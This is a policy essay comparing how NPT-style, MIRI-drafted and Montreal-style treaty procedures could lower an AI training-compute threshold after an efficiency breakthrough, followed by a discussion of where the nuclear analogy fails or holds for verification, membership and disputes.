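Suppose an AI treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and eighteen months after it enters into force, researchers find a training method that needs only a tenth of the computation. Developers could then stay within the limit while training a model that would previously have taken 10^25 FLOP, so the parties would have to lower the threshold to 10^23 FLOP to restore its original effect.

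Under an NPT-type clause, the first review would take place five years after entry into force, or three and a half years after the discovery. Delegates could discuss the problem earlier, at preparatory sessions, but even a successful conference could only recommend a lower number. A third of the parties could immediately demand an amendment conference, but no one could predict when an amendment would take effect, and it would bind only the states that ratified it.

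MIRI's clauses allow a much faster response. The Director-General could lower the threshold on the day of the discovery. In Scher and colleagues' version, keeping it there beyond 30 days requires approval from both the United States and China. The version for all countries requires at least a majority vote of the 15-member council described in *If Anyone Builds It*.

Scher and colleagues' draft has a second safeguard that works even during a deadlock. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both countries must authorise each run. A country that vetoed the lower threshold still could not use the new method in a large run without the other's consent. This default is better than the one for the threshold, because a run cannot go ahead if the two countries disagree.

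Secret training on unmonitored chips is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a run of 10^24 would take nearly two years. The new method would cut that to about ten weeks.

The Director-General could also reduce the permitted cluster size, but inspectors would then have to find many more chips. The draft gives governments 120 days to locate and register the original clusters, while an emergency order lasts only 30 days, so the order could expire before anyone had carried it out.

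Under a Montreal-type procedure, the parties would need notice of a proposed lower threshold six months before their yearly meeting. If they received it exactly six months before, they could adopt the change two years after the treaty entered into force, by a vote if they could not reach consensus.

The change would normally bind everyone six months after the depositary's notice. Counted from adoption, the wait is a little longer. The parties adopted one set of ozone adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The lower AI threshold would therefore bind developers about 12 to 14 months after the discovery, or after six months if the parties chose to apply it immediately. A proposal that missed the deadline by a week would probably wait another year.

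| Design | Who may act | Vote | Earliest binding change | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT-type review | All parties, at a review or an amendment conference | Consensus for a recommendation; a majority with several vetoes for an amendment | After ratification, with no fixed date | Old threshold stays |
| MIRI, two-country version | Director-General, then the United States and China | None for 30 days, then both countries | Same day | Old threshold returns after 30 days |
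| MIRI, version for all countries | Director-General, then a council of 15 | None for 30 days, then a majority | Same day | Old threshold returns after 30 days |
| Montreal-type adjustment | All parties, at a yearly meeting | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in each group | Six months; usually 12 to 14 | Old threshold stays |

Combining these would work better than using any one alone. The Director-General could issue an order at once, and it would last until the next yearly meeting, where the parties would confirm or reject it under the Montreal rule. A council majority could cancel the order sooner if it was a mistake.

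Even this combination assumes that a lower threshold would solve the problem. It would not be enough if the discovery made large-scale computation unnecessary. The parties would then need to amend the treaty, like ozone negotiators facing a chemical that their treaty did not list. *Article VIII* of MIRI's version for all countries partly addresses this by letting the treaty's staff redefine which research it restricts. That might slow further work on the method, but people would still know what the researchers had already published.

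### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison can show what will not work. Six differences seem especially important for the design of reviews.

The most advanced AI developers are private companies, whereas governments ran the early nuclear weapons programmes. Delegates at an AI review would have to answer for companies that know far more than they do. Those companies would have to give evidence despite having a financial interest in the result. Commercial secrecy can also stop an agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that concerns about proprietary information led the United States to reject a proposed verification method for biological weapons.

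AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. An NPT delegate can use much of what a predecessor knew five years earlier, but a delegate reviewing an AI treaty may find its main technical terms out of date. Hatz suggests that even the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

Verification would probably be weaker than under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, at least at first. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to see. Baker is fairly optimistic that governments could verify rules on large training runs by inspecting chips, if they develop secure methods in advance. He writes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but that all of them followed weaker ones. At the first AI review conference, governments would therefore probably have to judge compliance on incomplete evidence,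 and their most useful task might be to strengthen the inspections.

The NPT could also identify its privileged states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. No comparable event separates leading AI states from the rest, and the ranking can change. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. A list of leading states written into the treaty could be outdated by the first review, so the parties should update it by a fixed measure, such as each country's share of AI chips.

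An AI treaty might also start with very few members. Two governments can reach consensus more easily than 191, and they can meet whenever they like. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares UN-led and non-UN versions of a joint project to build AI with general human-level abilities. It considers the non-UN version less vulnerable to stalemate, but also less legitimate.

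A small group can still deadlock. If it has only two members, either can stop the process by staying away. The United States and Russia settled questions about New START in a two-member commission that decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, the commission had not met since October 2021.

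Finally, governments disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to need such a treaty. Several works in Hatz's survey contrast this disagreement with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. NPT delegates argue about who has kept which promises, but nearly all of them accept that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. At an AI review conference, some governments might dispute whether a treaty is needed at all, especially if its limits had worked and nothing had gone wrong.

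### Where it may hold

The unequal bargain of the NPT could easily reappear in an AI treaty. In Scher and colleagues' draft, every party accepts the same limits, but only two countries control the council, and countries that stay out lose access to advanced chips. Hatz reports a similar criticism of proposals for a "club" of technologically advanced states, which is that such a club could divide the world as the nuclear regime has. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to see AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage as equally unfair.

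Like the NPT, an AI treaty would probably combine immediate limits with promises for later. Several proposals in Hatz's survey offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint, and Miotti's draft leaves its enforcement agency to future negotiations. The NPT's record suggests that these promises would dominate the reviews, and that vague ones would cause the most trouble. Negotiators should give each promise a date, say who must carry it out and, where they can, delay some of the other side's obligations until the promise is kept.

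Outside disputes would also affect review conferences, and the most obvious is over Taiwan's status. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories, but China would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. It is not a party, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. That might work in quiet times, but during a crisis over the island, China or the United States could hold up the whole treaty over the wording of a paragraph about chip factories.

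Scher and colleagues' draft could also create disputes. It allows parties to attack AI facilities as a last resort, and the council reviews each attack afterwards. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably veto any finding against itself. The dispute would then move to the next review conference. As in 2026, delegates would have to assess the treaty with the attacker, and perhaps the country it had attacked, among the parties.
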